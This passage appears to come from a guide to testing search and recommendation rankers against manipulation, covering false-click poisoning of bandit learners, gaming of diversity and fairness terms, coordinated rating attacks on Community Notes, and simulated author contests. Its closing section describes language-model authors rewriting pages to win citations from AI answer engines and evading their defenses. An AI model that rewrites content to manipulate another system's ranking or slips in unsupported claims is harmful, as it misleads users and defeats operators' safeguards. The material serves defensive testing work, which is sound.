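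Effort declines because each new piece has less influence than the last on what the platform later recommends. The model has no separate trial phase, so it doesn't directly describe a potter who works hard for a month and then stops. But it suggests that the problem isn't limited to trials, since producers have less reason to keep trying in any system that responds less to new work as data accumulate.

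The proposed remedy is to permanently stop recommending any producer whose work falls below a set standard. If the standard is just under (β/P)^(1/c), where P is the number of producers, everyone meets it in every period except the last, when they have no future recommendations to lose. For ten producers and the values above, this standard is an effort of about 0.3. If the standard is too high, producers prefer to be lazy once and leave.

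This remedy assumes that the platform sees the true quality of every new piece, including those it didn't recommend. Hu and colleagues leave the case with partial feedback open. Noise would also make a permanent ban very harsh. In the trial with a bar of 3 sales per 100 displays, a mug that sells 5 times per 100 displays passed 88% of the time, so it would pass ten such checks in a row only 28% of the time. A gentler option is to judge items on their last few thousand displays, though an average over fewer displays is noisier and easier to distort.

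### Defences and what they cost

Some learning rules can tolerate a limited amount of false feedback. Jun and colleagues describe an early one by Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018). It chooses items partly at random, and the attacker has to decide how to change every item's result before knowing which item the system will pick. Feng and colleagues report that the loss under a later rule by Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019) grows with the number of items times the attacker's budget. With ten items and 1,000 false clicks, that term is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for ordinary rules facing sellers who can only inflate their own results. Ignoring constants, the later rule is therefore a worse choice for a site whose main problem is sellers inflating their own results rather than sabotage. Zeng and colleagues add that an attacker who sees the system's choice first is stronger than the kind these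 rules were designed to handle.

Liu and Lai (2020), in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, consider an attacker who secretly replaces the item the system chose with another. Their defence keeps the loss at most proportional to the total size of the attack or to log T, whichever is larger, where T is the number of rounds. But the operator has to set an upper limit on the attack's size in advance, without knowing how much an unknown rival will interfere.

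A simpler defence is to keep collecting real feedback on items that look bad. Zeng and colleagues note that if this feedback arrives at a steady rate, the attacker may have to keep adding false records at a steady rate too, so a small number would no longer be enough. In the two-mug example, if the site shows a random mug in 1% of displays, the better mug recovers from 200 false displays at about display 22,000 instead of 20 million. Without an attack, the site loses about one click per 1,000 displays by doing this. The loss is modest because there are only two mugs. With 200 mugs, each gets a hundredth as many random displays and recovers much more slowly. The site also keeps losing clicks indefinitely, as with any constant rate of exploration.

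Screening removes suspicious records before the system learns from them. If a filter catches 90% of false records, an attacker must produce ten times as many to have the same effect. That may be too expensive for a seller who pays five cents per click, but it adds little expense for a rival whose searches are free. The filter will also discard some real behavior. For example, if a newsletter sends 200 readers to look at a mug and none of them clicks, the traffic resembles an attack.

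Whatever filter it uses, a system should store individual records, not just each item's average and count. If it detects a fake account a month later, it can then delete that account's records and recalculate the averages. In the example, this immediately restores the better mug's rate to 80%.

A platform can also limit how much any account or group of accounts can move an item's average. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) proves that a system using one common learning method eventually learns the right behavior if the attacker can change each reward only by less than a certain threshold. When only the immediate result matters, the threshold is half the gap between the best option and the next. If one mug sells to 5 shoppers in 100 and another to 3, their order is safe as long as false feedback moves each average by less than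 one percentage point. After 1,000 displays of each mug, about ten false sales would raise the weaker mug's average by that much, and 250 false displays would lower the better mug's average by the same amount. The order of two nearly equal mugs is very easy to reverse, but shoppers lose little when that happens.

The platform can also count only purchases that buyers keep for 30 days, but a mug displayed 100 times a day will then have had 3,000 displays before its first sale counts. The delay also reduces the reward for effort. Earlier work proposed delaying the use of feedback to discourage gaming, but in Hu and colleagues' model this fails to produce good content because producers who discount the future don't wait for the reward. As a compromise, a site can rank new items on clicks, then replace the clicks with confirmed purchases as they come in. A wrong early ranking then lasts weeks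 instead of indefinitely, provided the item still gets enough displays to sell.

### The injection test

The tester can measure this with the simulator from the planted-copy test, where each item's true click rate is known. The tester adds increasing amounts of false feedback and counts how many displays move from the item that deserved them to another. For each amount, the tester does two series of runs, one in which a seller adds clicks to their own item and one in which a rival worsens the best item's record. The false feedback should enter as simulated visits rather than as database rows, so that it has to pass the site's filters.

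The table below shows estimates for the two mugs over 100,000 displays under UCB1. In the last two columns, the false displays arrive after the better mug's first 100 real displays.

| False records | Displays moved by clicks on the weaker mug | Displays moved by non-clicks on the better mug | The same non-clicks, with 1% of displays at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 120 | Almost none | Almost none |
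| 100 | 230 | 1,900 | 1,600 |
| 150 | 330 | 66,000 | 8,900 |
| 200 | 420 | 99,000 | 21,000 |

The first series rises in close to a straight line as the budget grows, by a little over two displays per false click. The second stays flat and then jumps. A tester who stopped at 50 false records would conclude that sabotage is harmless, so the budgets have to extend to the largest number of false records that anyone in the threat model could produce. Random displays make the increase gradual, which gives the operator time to notice.

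The table also shows which sellers have a reason to distort feedback. At five cents a click, 200 false clicks cost $10. If a display is worth half a cent to the seller, the 420 displays they bring are worth only $2.10. The rival's 200 searches cost almost nothing and shift displays worth $495. On a real site, those displays go to the next mug in the ranking, so the seller in second place has the strongest motive. A seller in twentieth place would have to suppress nineteen others first.

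The tester should try several schedules for each budget, including all the false feedback at the start, small batches and random times, and report the worst result. It also helps to repeat the test with a run ten times as long. With 200 false clicks on the weaker mug, the gain rises only from 420 displays to about 460. With 200 false non-clicks on the better mug, the number of displays moved rises about tenfold, because that mug is still not being shown when the run ends. If a fixed budget moves more displays the longer the system runs, the system isn't correcting the error, and the operator needs a defence that brings in new evidence.

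## Testing rewards for variety and balance

Clicks and sales give a ranker evidence about one item at a time, but a reward for balance also depends on the other items in the results. An author can therefore earn it without manipulating clicks or sales. Writing a page that looks different from the other results, or claiming to belong to a group that the rule favors, may be enough. The tester has to find out whether searchers benefit from the difference.

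### Two ways to reward variety

*Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes two common rules for rewarding variety. Both fill the results one place at a time and assume that a query has several aspects. Suppose half the people who search for "mug" want one for their desk and half want one for travel. The system estimates how similar each page is to each aspect, on a scale from 0 to 1, and averages these scores to get the page's relevance.

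The first rule, xMMR, rewards distance from the results already chosen:

score = λ · relevance + (1 − λ) · distance from the nearest page already chosen

λ (lambda), a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of relevance. The distance between two pages is the average squared difference between their similarities to each aspect.

The other rule, xQuAD, rewards pages for covering aspects that earlier results have not covered:

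score = λ · relevance + (1 − λ) · average of (similarity × share still uncovered)

The uncovered share of an aspect starts at 1. Each chosen page multiplies it by 1 minus the page's similarity to the aspect, so if the first page has a similarity of 0.9 to desk mugs, 0.1 of that aspect remains uncovered.

This example uses three pages and sets λ to 0.5. The scores are invented to show the arithmetic and could not all occur together under the similarity measure that Reinman and colleagues use.

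| Page | Desk mugs | Travel mugs | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A and B tie for first place, and A wins the tie-break. For second place, xMMR gives B half its relevance (0.25) plus 0.0002 for distance, a total of 0.2502. D gets 0.125 for relevance and 0.2425 for distance, a total of 0.3675, so it wins even though it is half as relevant as B. Under xQuAD, B wins second place by 0.299 to 0.2375.

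Choosing D over B is good for shoppers if D really is a passable travel mug. Those who want a desk mug have already found one in A, and B would have offered the others very little. But the ranker uses only estimated similarities. If D is another desk mug whose seller cut the word "desk" and added a line about commuting, it could get the same scores without being any use to travelers.

About five-sixths of D's distance from A comes from being irrelevant to desk mugs, and only one-sixth from being better for travel. If D's seller added accurate information that raised its desk-mug similarity from 0 to 0.4, D's score would fall from 0.3675 to 0.3275. A seller can therefore score higher under xMMR by leaving out useful information.

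xMMR can even reward a page about neither kind of mug. With λ at 0.5, such a page scores 0.205 as a candidate for second place and loses to B. With λ at 0.4, it scores 0.246 and beats B, which scores 0.200. Under xQuAD, such a page always scores zero because both parts of the formula depend on similarity.

### What authors do in response

These examples treat the pages as fixed, but authors can rewrite them. Reinman and colleagues ask whether the rewriting settles into an equilibrium, and whether the pages then differ from each other. They place pages and aspects in a space where closer means more similar. An author's payoff is the benefit users get from the author's page, given its rank and the pages above it.

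Under xQuAD, if the aspects are symmetric, every author's best choice is the same page, whatever the others do. Two aspects are symmetric when users want them equally often. For example, if desk mugs are at 0 on a line and travel mugs at 1, and similarity is one minus the squared distance, a page at 0.5 has a similarity of 0.75 to each. Once the system has chosen that page, both aspects are 25% uncovered. Their relative importance has not changed, so the best second page is also at 0.5, and a rule meant to produce variety leads to identical pages.

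This result depends heavily on the similarity measure, which gives compromise pages high scores. If a page split between the two uses satisfied each group only 40%, a page devoted to one use would have a higher average, 50%. A tester should check how the site's measure scores a compromise page before relying on the theorem.

When the aspects are unequal, there may be no equilibrium. Reinman and colleagues give an example with three authors in which 75% of users want the aspect at 0 and 25% want the one at 1. The authors can keep moving their pages in response to each other. The first author settles at 0.25, the weighted average. The ranker's score for second place is then highest for a page at about 0.33, because half of that score is still plain relevance. But an author in second place earns the most with a page at 0.75, which serves the minority that the first page neglects.

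If the second author goes to 0.75, the third can take second place by moving to 0.74, which is slightly closer to the value the ranker scores highest. The two keep undercutting each other until one reaches 0.33, where nobody can outrank it. The other then moves to about 0.93 to have the minority to itself. That is far enough away for the author at 0.33 to return to 0.75 without losing second place, and the cycle repeats.

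When a corpus (the pages a system searches) is unstable in this way, its pages keep changing even though users' needs do not. Authors spend effort on edits that bring no lasting gain. The system's data on each page also go out of date, since clicks on last week's version may be a poor guide to this week's. But stability alone is a poor goal, because a corpus of identical pages would be perfectly stable.

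Under xMMR, a page identical to one ranked above it earns nothing, so authors have a reason to publish different pages. With two authors, there is always an equilibrium in which the author who wins ties publishes the most relevant page and the other publishes the best page that differs from it. With three authors, any equilibrium has three different pages, but sometimes no equilibrium exists. Reinman and colleagues show this can happen when two equally popular aspects are close together, at 0 and 0.1, though their argument rests partly on numerical calculation.

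### Ranking by the benefit to users

In the chase, the ranker favored a different second page from the one that paid its author best. Reinman and colleagues remove this conflict with utility-induced ranking, which scores a page by the benefit it would bring users in the next free place. They apply it to two measures of benefit:

coverage score = average of (similarity × share still uncovered)

novelty score = average of (similarity × smallest squared difference from the pages already chosen)

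They proved that ranking this way always leaves page authors with at least one equilibrium. The proof assumes that a page benefits users more the higher it ranks, and that this benefit doesn't depend on the pages below it.

The coverage score ends the chase, because the second author goes to 0.75 and nobody can take that place by moving closer to 0.33. But the two pages together leave the aspects in their original proportions, so the third author's best page is at 0.25, a copy of the first. If users want both aspects equally often, all the pages are still identical. The novelty score, by contrast, guarantees that no two pages are the same in equilibrium.

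Reinman and colleagues simulated up to ten authors to see whether they would reach an equilibrium, since an equilibrium is of little use if authors never find it. In each round, one randomly chosen author looked for a change that would raise their payoff, trying steps that ranged from small to very large. Under both scores, every run reached a point where no available step brought a noticeable gain.

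Neither result guarantees that the variety is useful. The table adds two pages to the earlier example and shows each page's score for second place, after A. E is about neither kind of mug, and F is a weaker version of A, with similarities of 0.3 and 0.1.

| Page | xMMR | xQuAD | Novelty score | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, nearly the same as A | 0.2502 | 0.299 | 0.0002 | 0.098 |
| D, a passable travel mug | 0.3675 | 0.2375 | 0.040 | 0.225 |
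| E, off topic | 0.205 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F, a weaker version of A | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.054 | 0.060 |

The novelty score is the only one of the four rules that guarantees different pages, but in this example it ranks F second, although F has nothing that A lacks. The rule squares the difference, so a page earns credit for differing from A even if it differs only by being worse. The coverage score selects D, the only page that gives travelers something substantial.

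The theory assumes that authors know the ranking rule exactly, compete for a single query, can edit without penalty, and can place a page anywhere in the space. When authors compete for several versions of a query, they may not reach an equilibrium, according to earlier work that Nachimovsky and colleagues cite.

The model's most important assumption for gaming is that an author's payoff equals the benefit to users. The model calculates that benefit from the ranker's own similarities, so a desk mug that passes for a travel mug counts as useful to travelers. Reinman and colleagues also limit authors to edits that do not lower a page's quality. Because they study honest competition, a proof of stability does not show that a system can resist deceptive pages.

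### Variety and herding in an experiment

Rankings that ignore variety cause a different problem, called herding. Authors who do not know the ranking rule copy the first-place page because it is their best clue to the rule. Herding can spread bad content as easily as good. In competitions described in *Driving the Herd* (Goren, Kurland and colleagues, 2021), the organizers planted pages at the top of the ranking that were either irrelevant to the query or covered only one side of it, and the participants' own pages took on the same faults. The paper warns that authors could exploit this to steer what others write.

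Mordo, Reinman and colleagues (2025), in *Ameliorating the Herding Effect Driven by Search Engines using Diversity-Based Ranking*, examined whether a reward for variety weakens herding. An earlier version, *Search results diversification in competitive search* (2025), sets out a model in which first place is worth 1, second place less and the rest nothing. The system ranks any page too similar to the winner below all the pages that are different enough.

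Authors in this model do not know the ranking rule, but each ranking lets them exclude some possibilities. They choose the page that limits how much they could lose by being wrong about the remaining ones. Mordo and colleagues proved that a stable outcome exists in every round. From some point on, some authors conclude that they cannot come first, so they aim for second place by keeping their pages distant from the winner's.

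Mordo and colleagues ran ranking competitions in which people repeatedly edited their pages to rise in the results. The system ranked pages by relevance alone in some competitions and by both relevance and variety in others. It estimated relevance from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. When variety counted, participants copied the winner less and the pages differed more in content.

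The experiment supports the model's main prediction with real authors, who were free to depart from the theory's assumptions. It is good evidence that a variety reward changes what people write. But a page can differ from the winner because it answers another need or because it is worse, and either difference raises a measure of content diversity. Site operators need a separate measure to find out whether searchers benefit.

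### Claiming a favored label

Some balance terms spread exposure among groups of sellers or categories of product instead of comparing pages. A seller can game these terms by claiming a group or category that it doesn't belong to. Research on variety in competitive search does not cover this attack, and no published experiment seems to have tested it on a working ranker, so the figures that follow are only calculations.

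Suppose the craft marketplace reserves 20% of its 100,000 monthly displays for independent makers. With 20 genuine makers, each gets 1,000 displays. If 20 resellers of factory mugs also tick the "independent maker" box, each shop gets 500. The genuine makers lose half of the exposure meant for them, but the group still receives 20% of displays, so a fairness measure that relies on sellers' own labels can't detect the loss.

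At half a cent per display, ticking the box earns a reseller $2.50 a month and costs nothing. If the marketplace checks each label with a probability of 5% a month, the penalty for a false label has to exceed $50 to make it unprofitable. Checks will also hurt some honest sellers, because some real potters will lack the documents to prove that they work alone.

Sellers can use the same tactic with categories. If a page of gift ideas has one slot for mugs and one for planters, a mug seller might compete with 199 other mugs for the mug slot but only three planters for the planter slot. Listing the mug as a planter greatly improves its chances. The system could assign categories itself from the text and photographs, but the seller controls those too.

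To measure the value of a label, the tester can run the same listings through a test copy of the ranker twice, changing only the label. The payoff from a false claim is the number of extra displays multiplied by the value of each display. The tester then compares this payoff with the cost of getting the label past the site's checks.

### Posing as the other side

Ranking can also reward agreement between people who usually disagree. The best-studied case is Community Notes, in which users of the social network X write short corrections to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. X publishes a note only if people with different viewpoints find it helpful. Meta, TikTok and Google have adopted similar systems.

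The core of the method predicts each rating as a sum:

rating = general average + rater's leniency + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for most of its support and the note's score stays low. A note needs a score above 0.40 to be published, so simple vote-stuffing by one side is ineffective. But the system infers a rater's viewpoint from past ratings, which the rater chooses.

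Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, tested whether one group could therefore pose as both camps. They ran X's published code offline on its real ratings. Their 100 simulated accounts acquired apparent viewpoints across most of the range found among real users. The researchers then calculated how many added ratings each recent note would need to pass the publication threshold.

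Fewer than ten ratings could raise 7.0% of below-median notes above the threshold when the ratings used only viewpoints that the simulated accounts had reached, and 10.7% when they used the wider range of viewpoints that some real users have. Of all notes below the threshold, 27.2% to 31.6% could be raised this way, but none of those with scores low enough to count as unhelpful could be. A low score does not prove that a note is false, so these shares measure only how easily the ranking can be moved. The harm would depend on which notes an attacker chose.

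Selvam and colleagues estimate that promoting one note costs $30.50, or $3 for each of ten accounts plus five cents per rating. Their estimate leaves out the ratings that give each account its apparent viewpoint. Each simulated account cast 100 of these ratings, which would add $50 for ten accounts at the same price. An attacker could reuse the accounts, though X looks for groups that keep rating the same notes. X also requires helpful ratings from both sides, but a group of accounts posing as both sides meets that condition.

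Several of the researchers work on Community Notes for X's parent company, and X added another safeguard because of the research. The system recalculates a note's score using only the ratings it asked contributors for, and withholds the note if the two scores differ too much. An attacker's accounts count toward the second score only if the system happens to ask them for a rating. If it asked 1% of raters, the attacker would need a hundred times as many accounts, which would cost about $3,000. That figure comes from the cost model and hasn't been confirmed by an attack on the live system. It also assumes that no one else rates the note, but publication attracts new ratings, which may bring a bad note down again.

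In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite aim, keeping helpful notes from appearing. They ran the same public code on invented raters and notes, so they knew each note's true quality. Each simulation had 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. Some raters marked down helpful notes that leaned one way and rated everything else honestly.

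When about 20% of raters did this, the system published none of the helpful notes on the targeted side, while notes on the other side were unaffected. Between 5% and 19% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes, depending on how polarized the honest raters were and which notes they preferred to rate. The code has a filter that removes raters who often disagree with the outcome. In a related test, where dishonest raters marked down helpful notes on both sides, the filter failed once they made up about 12% of all raters, because by then they were shifting the outcome.

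These percentages would be hard to reach with fake accounts. X's data from June 2025 contain about 1.15 million raters, so 5% would be about 58,000 accounts, which would cost over $170,000 a month at $3 each. A political movement might not have to pay, because its own members could submit the dishonest ratings. The exact thresholds are also uncertain. Even with no dishonest raters in the simulation, the code failed to publish 30% to 40% of helpful notes under the most favorable realistic settings, and real raters may behave differently from the simulated ones.

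A tester of such a system can repeat the calculation by Selvam and colleagues and report how many items a given number of ratings would move. The tester can also check whether an unfavorable rating ever raises an item's score. Selvam and colleagues found that this can happen under the Community Notes formula, and they consider it undesirable. If one side is being suppressed, the number of its published items should drop. Truong and colleagues warn, though, that the system's own estimates of which side a note belongs to become unreliable during an attack, so the tester needs labels from another source.

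### The empty-variety test

To test a reward based on differences between pages, the tester can plant pages that look different but add nothing new. The tester takes the top-ranked page for a query and lists the questions that page answers. The tester then writes several variants of the page, adds them one at a time to a test copy of the index, and records each variant's rank with the variety term on and off.

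| Page added | If the variety term raises its rank |
|---|---|
| The same facts in other words | The system mistakes wording for content |
| The same facts in another format, such as questions and answers | The system mistakes layout for content |
| The same page with half the facts removed | Being worse counts as being different |
| The same page plus paragraphs on an unrelated subject | Off-topic material creates distance |
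| The same page plus an empty claim to meet a second need | A mention counts as coverage |
| A new page that really meets the second need | The term works as intended |

Judges who do not know the ranks should read the top page and then the variant, and mark which further questions the variant answers. This matters most for changes of format, because a clear table may help readers who could not follow the original text. A variant that the judges find helpful belongs with the useful pages.

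The tester repeats this for perhaps 50 queries. Suppose that without the variety term, empty variants reach the top five for 3 queries and useful new pages for 10, and that with the term these numbers rise to 21 and 30. The term has then given 18 places to empty pages and 20 to useful ones, so almost half of its effect is wasted. A tester who measured only how varied the results are would have counted all 38 as successes.

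The fix depends on which variants rise in the ranking. If rewording alone raises a page, the similarity measure needs work. If pages with facts removed rise, the site can reward coverage instead of distance, or require a minimum similarity to at least one aspect. In the example with five pages, a minimum of 0.4 would exclude E and F but keep D. A minimum average relevance of 0.3 would exclude D too, and travelers would lose the only page written for them. An empty claim to meet a second need is the hardest case, because both xMMR and xQuAD can reward it. To detect it, the site needs evidence from the people who wanted that aspect, such as purchases they didn't return.

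The tester should also try every value of λ that the site might use, since a small change let the off-topic page overtake B. Finally, the tester should check whether a rival can use the variety term to push down someone else's page, by taking a good page and adding a near copy with slightly higher relevance. The original should drop by at most one place without the variety term, but with it the original may fall behind much weaker pages, as B fell behind D. On the craft marketplace, this would cost the rival a $0.20 listing fee.

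## Running repeated competitions against the rule

The earlier tests, which used planted pages and false clicks, measure the effect of a single move, but real authors see the result and try again. A page with nothing new might rank eighth today and first after ten rounds of edits, and by then other authors may have started copying it. To find these effects, a tester can run a repeated competition, in which several players edit their pages, see the new ranking and edit again. Nachimovsky and colleagues argue that search research needs more such simulations, because a test on a fixed collection of documents cannot show how authors respond to a ranking.

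### Students competing for first place

*Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (Raifer, Raiber and colleagues, 2017) reports the first controlled competitions of this kind. Students started from an example of a relevant document and revised their own texts of up to 150 words over eight rounds, without knowing how the ranker worked. According to the page for the ASRC dataset, which contains the results, each student took part in three contests, and nearly every contest had five competitors.

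Students who lost tended to copy content from the pages that had ranked highest, which is the herding described earlier. So if one author finds a loophole, others can copy it without understanding why it works. The tester should add up the harm from all the players' pages, since the imitators' pages together may do more harm than the page that first used the loophole.

*Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics* (2020) partly checked the student competitions against real websites. It collected archived versions of pages that ranked highest for a set of test queries and found that some of their changes over time matched those in the competitions. But web pages change for many reasons, so the match does not prove that page authors were responding to rankings.

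### Competing for several queries

A seller usually wants a listing to rank for more than one search. Nachimovsky and Raiber (2024), in *Competitive Retrieval*, therefore had 84 students compete for ten rounds on 30 topics, each with three queries. Each contest had five players. Two or three were students and the rest were bots, most of which used GPT-3.5 to write. The students did not know about the bots. The four competitions differed in whether students could use AI writing tools and in the ranker. One ranker combined nine features of a page, and the other was a neural network.

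Losing pages again came to resemble the winners, though less so when students could use AI tools. With the feature-based ranker, at least 65% of the pages that won any of a topic's three queries won all three, compared with less than 9% with the neural ranker. A page that successfully manipulated the feature-based ranker would therefore often win every query on the topic, which a contest for a single query could not reveal.

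Judges found more than 97% of the students' pages relevant, and most pages were free of spam and keyword stuffing. But the organizers had warned the students about keyword stuffing, so these results are weak evidence of how a seller would behave.

Nachimovsky and Raiber also proved that a contest for several queries may have no equilibrium, and that authors may fail to reach one that exists. In their model, each page divides its emphasis among the queries, in shares that add up to at most 1. A page ranks higher for a query as that query's share rises, until the share reaches a set point, here 0.5. The table shows the edits of two authors who compete for three queries and always make the best available edit.

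| Step | Author A's shares | Author B's shares | Queries won by A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.3, 0.4, 0 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 2 and 1 |
| B edits | 0.3, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0 and 3 |
| A edits | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 2 and 1 |
| B edits | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0, 0.4, 0.3 | 1 and 2 |

The last row is the same as the first, but with the authors' roles swapped and the first and third queries exchanged, so the same sequence can repeat forever. The competition still has an equilibrium, because if both authors split their pages equally between the same two queries, neither could gain by changing. If the best share were above 0.5, two authors competing for three queries would have no equilibrium.

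### Choosing the players

People find tricks that nobody has programmed, and they get bored or discouraged as real sellers do. But they are slow, and the tester has to recruit them again for every change to the rule. An optimizer, a program that tries many edits and keeps those that raise its payoff, is faster and more thorough. It suits a worst-case test in which the player knows the rule, though it may produce pages that no seller would publish. Language models write readable pages and can replay the contest after each change.

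Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025), in *CSP*, built a simulator for contests between language models. They compared two sets of these contests with a student competition from their earlier work on variety. All the contests had four players and used the same ranker. After seven rounds, the students' contests averaged 3.8 distinct pages out of four, while the two sets of model contests averaged 3.75 and 3.6. The models' pages were also more alike in wording. Crowd workers rated the quality of the models' winning pages at 2.3 to 2.7 out of 3, and that of the students' pages at about 2.1.

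The published figures imply that the best student won about 4.6 of seven rounds on average, whereas the best of four equally good players would win about 3.2 by luck. The best model won about 10.5 of 30 rounds, close to the 10.3 expected by luck, so no model stood out. A skilled participant is most likely to find a loophole, so a contest between equals may understate the gain from gaming. The tester can correct for this by giving one player a stronger model, more attempts per round or knowledge of the rule.

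The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether AI makes pages more alike. Students with AI tools copied less than students without them, but the simulated authors copied more than students did. This is probably because the students wrote their own prompts, while all the simulated authors in a contest used the same small model with the same instructions, apart from an assigned persona such as an English teacher or a professional editor. Using a mix of models would probably be closer to a real market.

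The choice of model also affects the result. In contests with five players, those built on the model Gemma copied so much that only about half of their pages remained distinct. Mordo and colleagues found that the model that wrote the pages affected the contest more than the ranker did. Each rule therefore needs a run with every model, because a tester who tries the old rule with one model and the new rule with another could mistake a difference between the models for an effect of the rule.

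### Feedback, payoff and rounds

After each round, players should see what a real seller would see, usually the ranking and the competing pages. The format also matters. In the simulator, models given full rankings copied slightly more than models given only pairs of pages with the better one marked. A second series can repeat the full-knowledge test over several rounds.

The payoff should be as close as possible to what sellers earn, minus the cost of editing, because players will exploit any difference. In the competition with three queries, a student's bonus depended on the median of the page's three ranks, so a page that came first, second and third earned half a point. Nachimovsky and Raiber collected 44 of the prompts that students gave to AI tools, and in one of them the student pointed out that doing well on two queries was enough. That student had found a weakness in the experiment's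 scoring, from which we can learn little about the ranker.

The test should include rules that keep a contest lively, such as a penalty for copying, only if the real site has them. Some human competitions penalized copying, and the simulator supports such a penalty. When Mordo and colleagues told models not to copy, the pages became more distinct, but their quality and relevance were lower in most rounds.

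Volunteers may tolerate only seven or eight rounds, which is too few to tell whether play has settled. Simulated authors can continue for 30 rounds or more. A reasonable stopping rule is to run the contest until the measurements level off, then continue for the same number of rounds to see whether they stay level.

The tester also needs two reference runs. In the first, nobody edits anything, which shows how much value users would get without gaming. In the second, players compete with the exploration bonus or balance term switched off. Without the second run, the tester might blame either one for damage that ordinary competition causes. In the simulator, for example, the quality of the models' winning pages tended to fall slightly over the rounds, even though the rankers had no bonus.

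Each round, the tester records the players' gain and the harm to users, as defined in the threat model. The tester should ideally also record the number of distinct pages, the similarity of the two top-ranked pages, the size of each player's edits, and the share of rounds won by the best player. Judges who do not know which round a page comes from should rate its quality.

### Authors who write to be cited

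Some search engines now write an answer and cite a few pages in it, so authors compete for citations as well as rankings. Generative engine optimization means rewriting a page to get it cited. Xu and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, simulated it as a repeated game. In each round, a language model acting for the author is given the engine's current defense and rewrites the page. The engine receives only the old and new versions, infers what the author is doing and adjusts its defense.

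In the five-round run on shopping queries described earlier, the engine's warning about manipulation soon lost its effect. After the early rounds, the rewritten pages were worse than the originals, and answer quality stayed below its no-attack level. One page about the video game ARK ended up with the claim "over 100 unique dinosaurs", which the original did not support.

#### Why penalties stall

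Xu and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which the engine chooses how strongly to penalize signs of manipulation. Its best choice has the form

penalty strength = (B − C·ρ) / K, or zero if that is negative

B is how much manipulated visibility a small penalty removes, and C is the loss from demoting good pages by mistake. ρ (rho) is the correlation between a page's quality and its signs of manipulation, and K sets how fast the loss from a stronger penalty grows. With invented values of 0.3 for B, 0.4 for C and 0.5 for K, the best strength is 0.4 when ρ is 0.25. It falls to zero when ρ reaches 0.75, because any penalty would then hit too many good pages to be worthwhile. Authors also have a reason to manipulate good pages, because those pages already attract more citations.

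A penalty also gives authors no reason to add anything useful. Once they have made the improvements that benefit them and hidden the tricks the engine looks for, they have nothing to gain from further changes and stop, even though users have gained nothing.

#### Credit for checkable claims

The proposed remedy adds a reward. A language model compares the new version of a page with the old one and counts the claims that the old version supports and the new one makes easier to find. The page then receives

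credit = λ · min(cap, c·n)

final score = suspicion − credit

Here n is the number of such claims, c is the credit per claim, and λ (lambda) sets the strength of the reward. Suspicion is the size of the edit multiplied by how closely the page matches known tricks. The engine places pages with lower scores earlier in the material it reads, but it doesn't remove any pages.

In an example from Xu and colleagues, a page about earbuds brings forward three facts from its earlier version: an eight-hour battery, sweat resistance and the weight of each bud. Phrases such as "industry-leading" receive no credit. The numbers below are invented and use λ = 1, a credit of 0.1 per claim and a cap of 0.25.

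| Rewrite | Suspicion | Claims | Credit | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three facts moved to the top | 0.20 | 3 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slogans and the three facts | 0.40 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Slogans only | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

The cap matters most in the third row. Without it, splitting the three facts into six small claims would earn 0.6 and more than cancel the penalty for the slogans. With the cap, the facts still offset more than half of that penalty. Xu and colleagues concede that authors may repeat or split claims to approach the cap. A tester should therefore compare the cap with the penalty for the worst manipulation, because a high cap lets facts offset the penalty for dishonest claims.

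#### What the experiments found

The experiments covered three sets of queries and three answer engines. They compared the credit scheme with three other defenses: the warning, a filter that rejects suspicious pages, and a filter that deletes suspicious phrases. The overall result is the sum of two percentages: the share of the rewritten pages' visibility that the defense removes, and the change in their visibility from before the rewriting to after the defense. Each cell shows the sum for the credit scheme, then the best result among the other three.

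| Answer engine | Shopping | General questions | Research questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16.6 / 0.7 | 8.1 / 0.7 | 6.3 / 0.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.7 / 1.0 | 5.0 / −0.2 | 3.3 / 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.6 / 1.5 | 24.3 / 3.7 | 20.3 / 0.9 |

The lead averages 12.1 points and ranges from 2.2 to 24.1. On the shopping queries, Xu and colleagues also tried five rewriting methods, and the credit scheme did best against each of them. When they removed the penalty and kept the credit, the sum became negative, because authors collected the credit without being penalized for their tricks.

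By definition, the sum equals the visibility that authors would gain by rewriting without a defense, multiplied by the share of visibility that the defense leaves, so the lead doesn't mean that the scheme blocks 12 points more manipulation. For Gemini on shopping queries, rewriting would raise visibility from 100 to about 119 without the defense, but only to 102 with it. The defense removes 14.4% of visibility and leaves the author 2.2% above the start, for a sum of 16.6. In the corresponding run with the warning, undefended rewriting would have raised visibility by less than 1%, so even a perfect defense could not have scored well. For the same reason, a rule that made rewriting pointless would score zero.

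Direct ratings of quality are more informative and show a smaller advantage for the credit scheme. On a scale from 0 to 1, a language model gave the rewritten shopping pages an average of 0.760 under the credit scheme, 0.741 under the filter that rejects pages and 0.724 under the warning. The answers scored 0.520, 0.515 and 0.506, in the same order. The credit scheme led to better pages, but the answers users saw improved little.

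The scheme still did much better than the warning when the author knew the rule. Xu and colleagues argue that this is because the most effective way to exploit the rule is to add checkable content. That is true only as long as the model that counts claims is hard to fool.

In the test with an outside "support page", checking claims against that page let invented claims through and removed almost all the credit that the rewrites earned. The scheme therefore relies on the earlier version of the rewritten page, so new pages get no credit.

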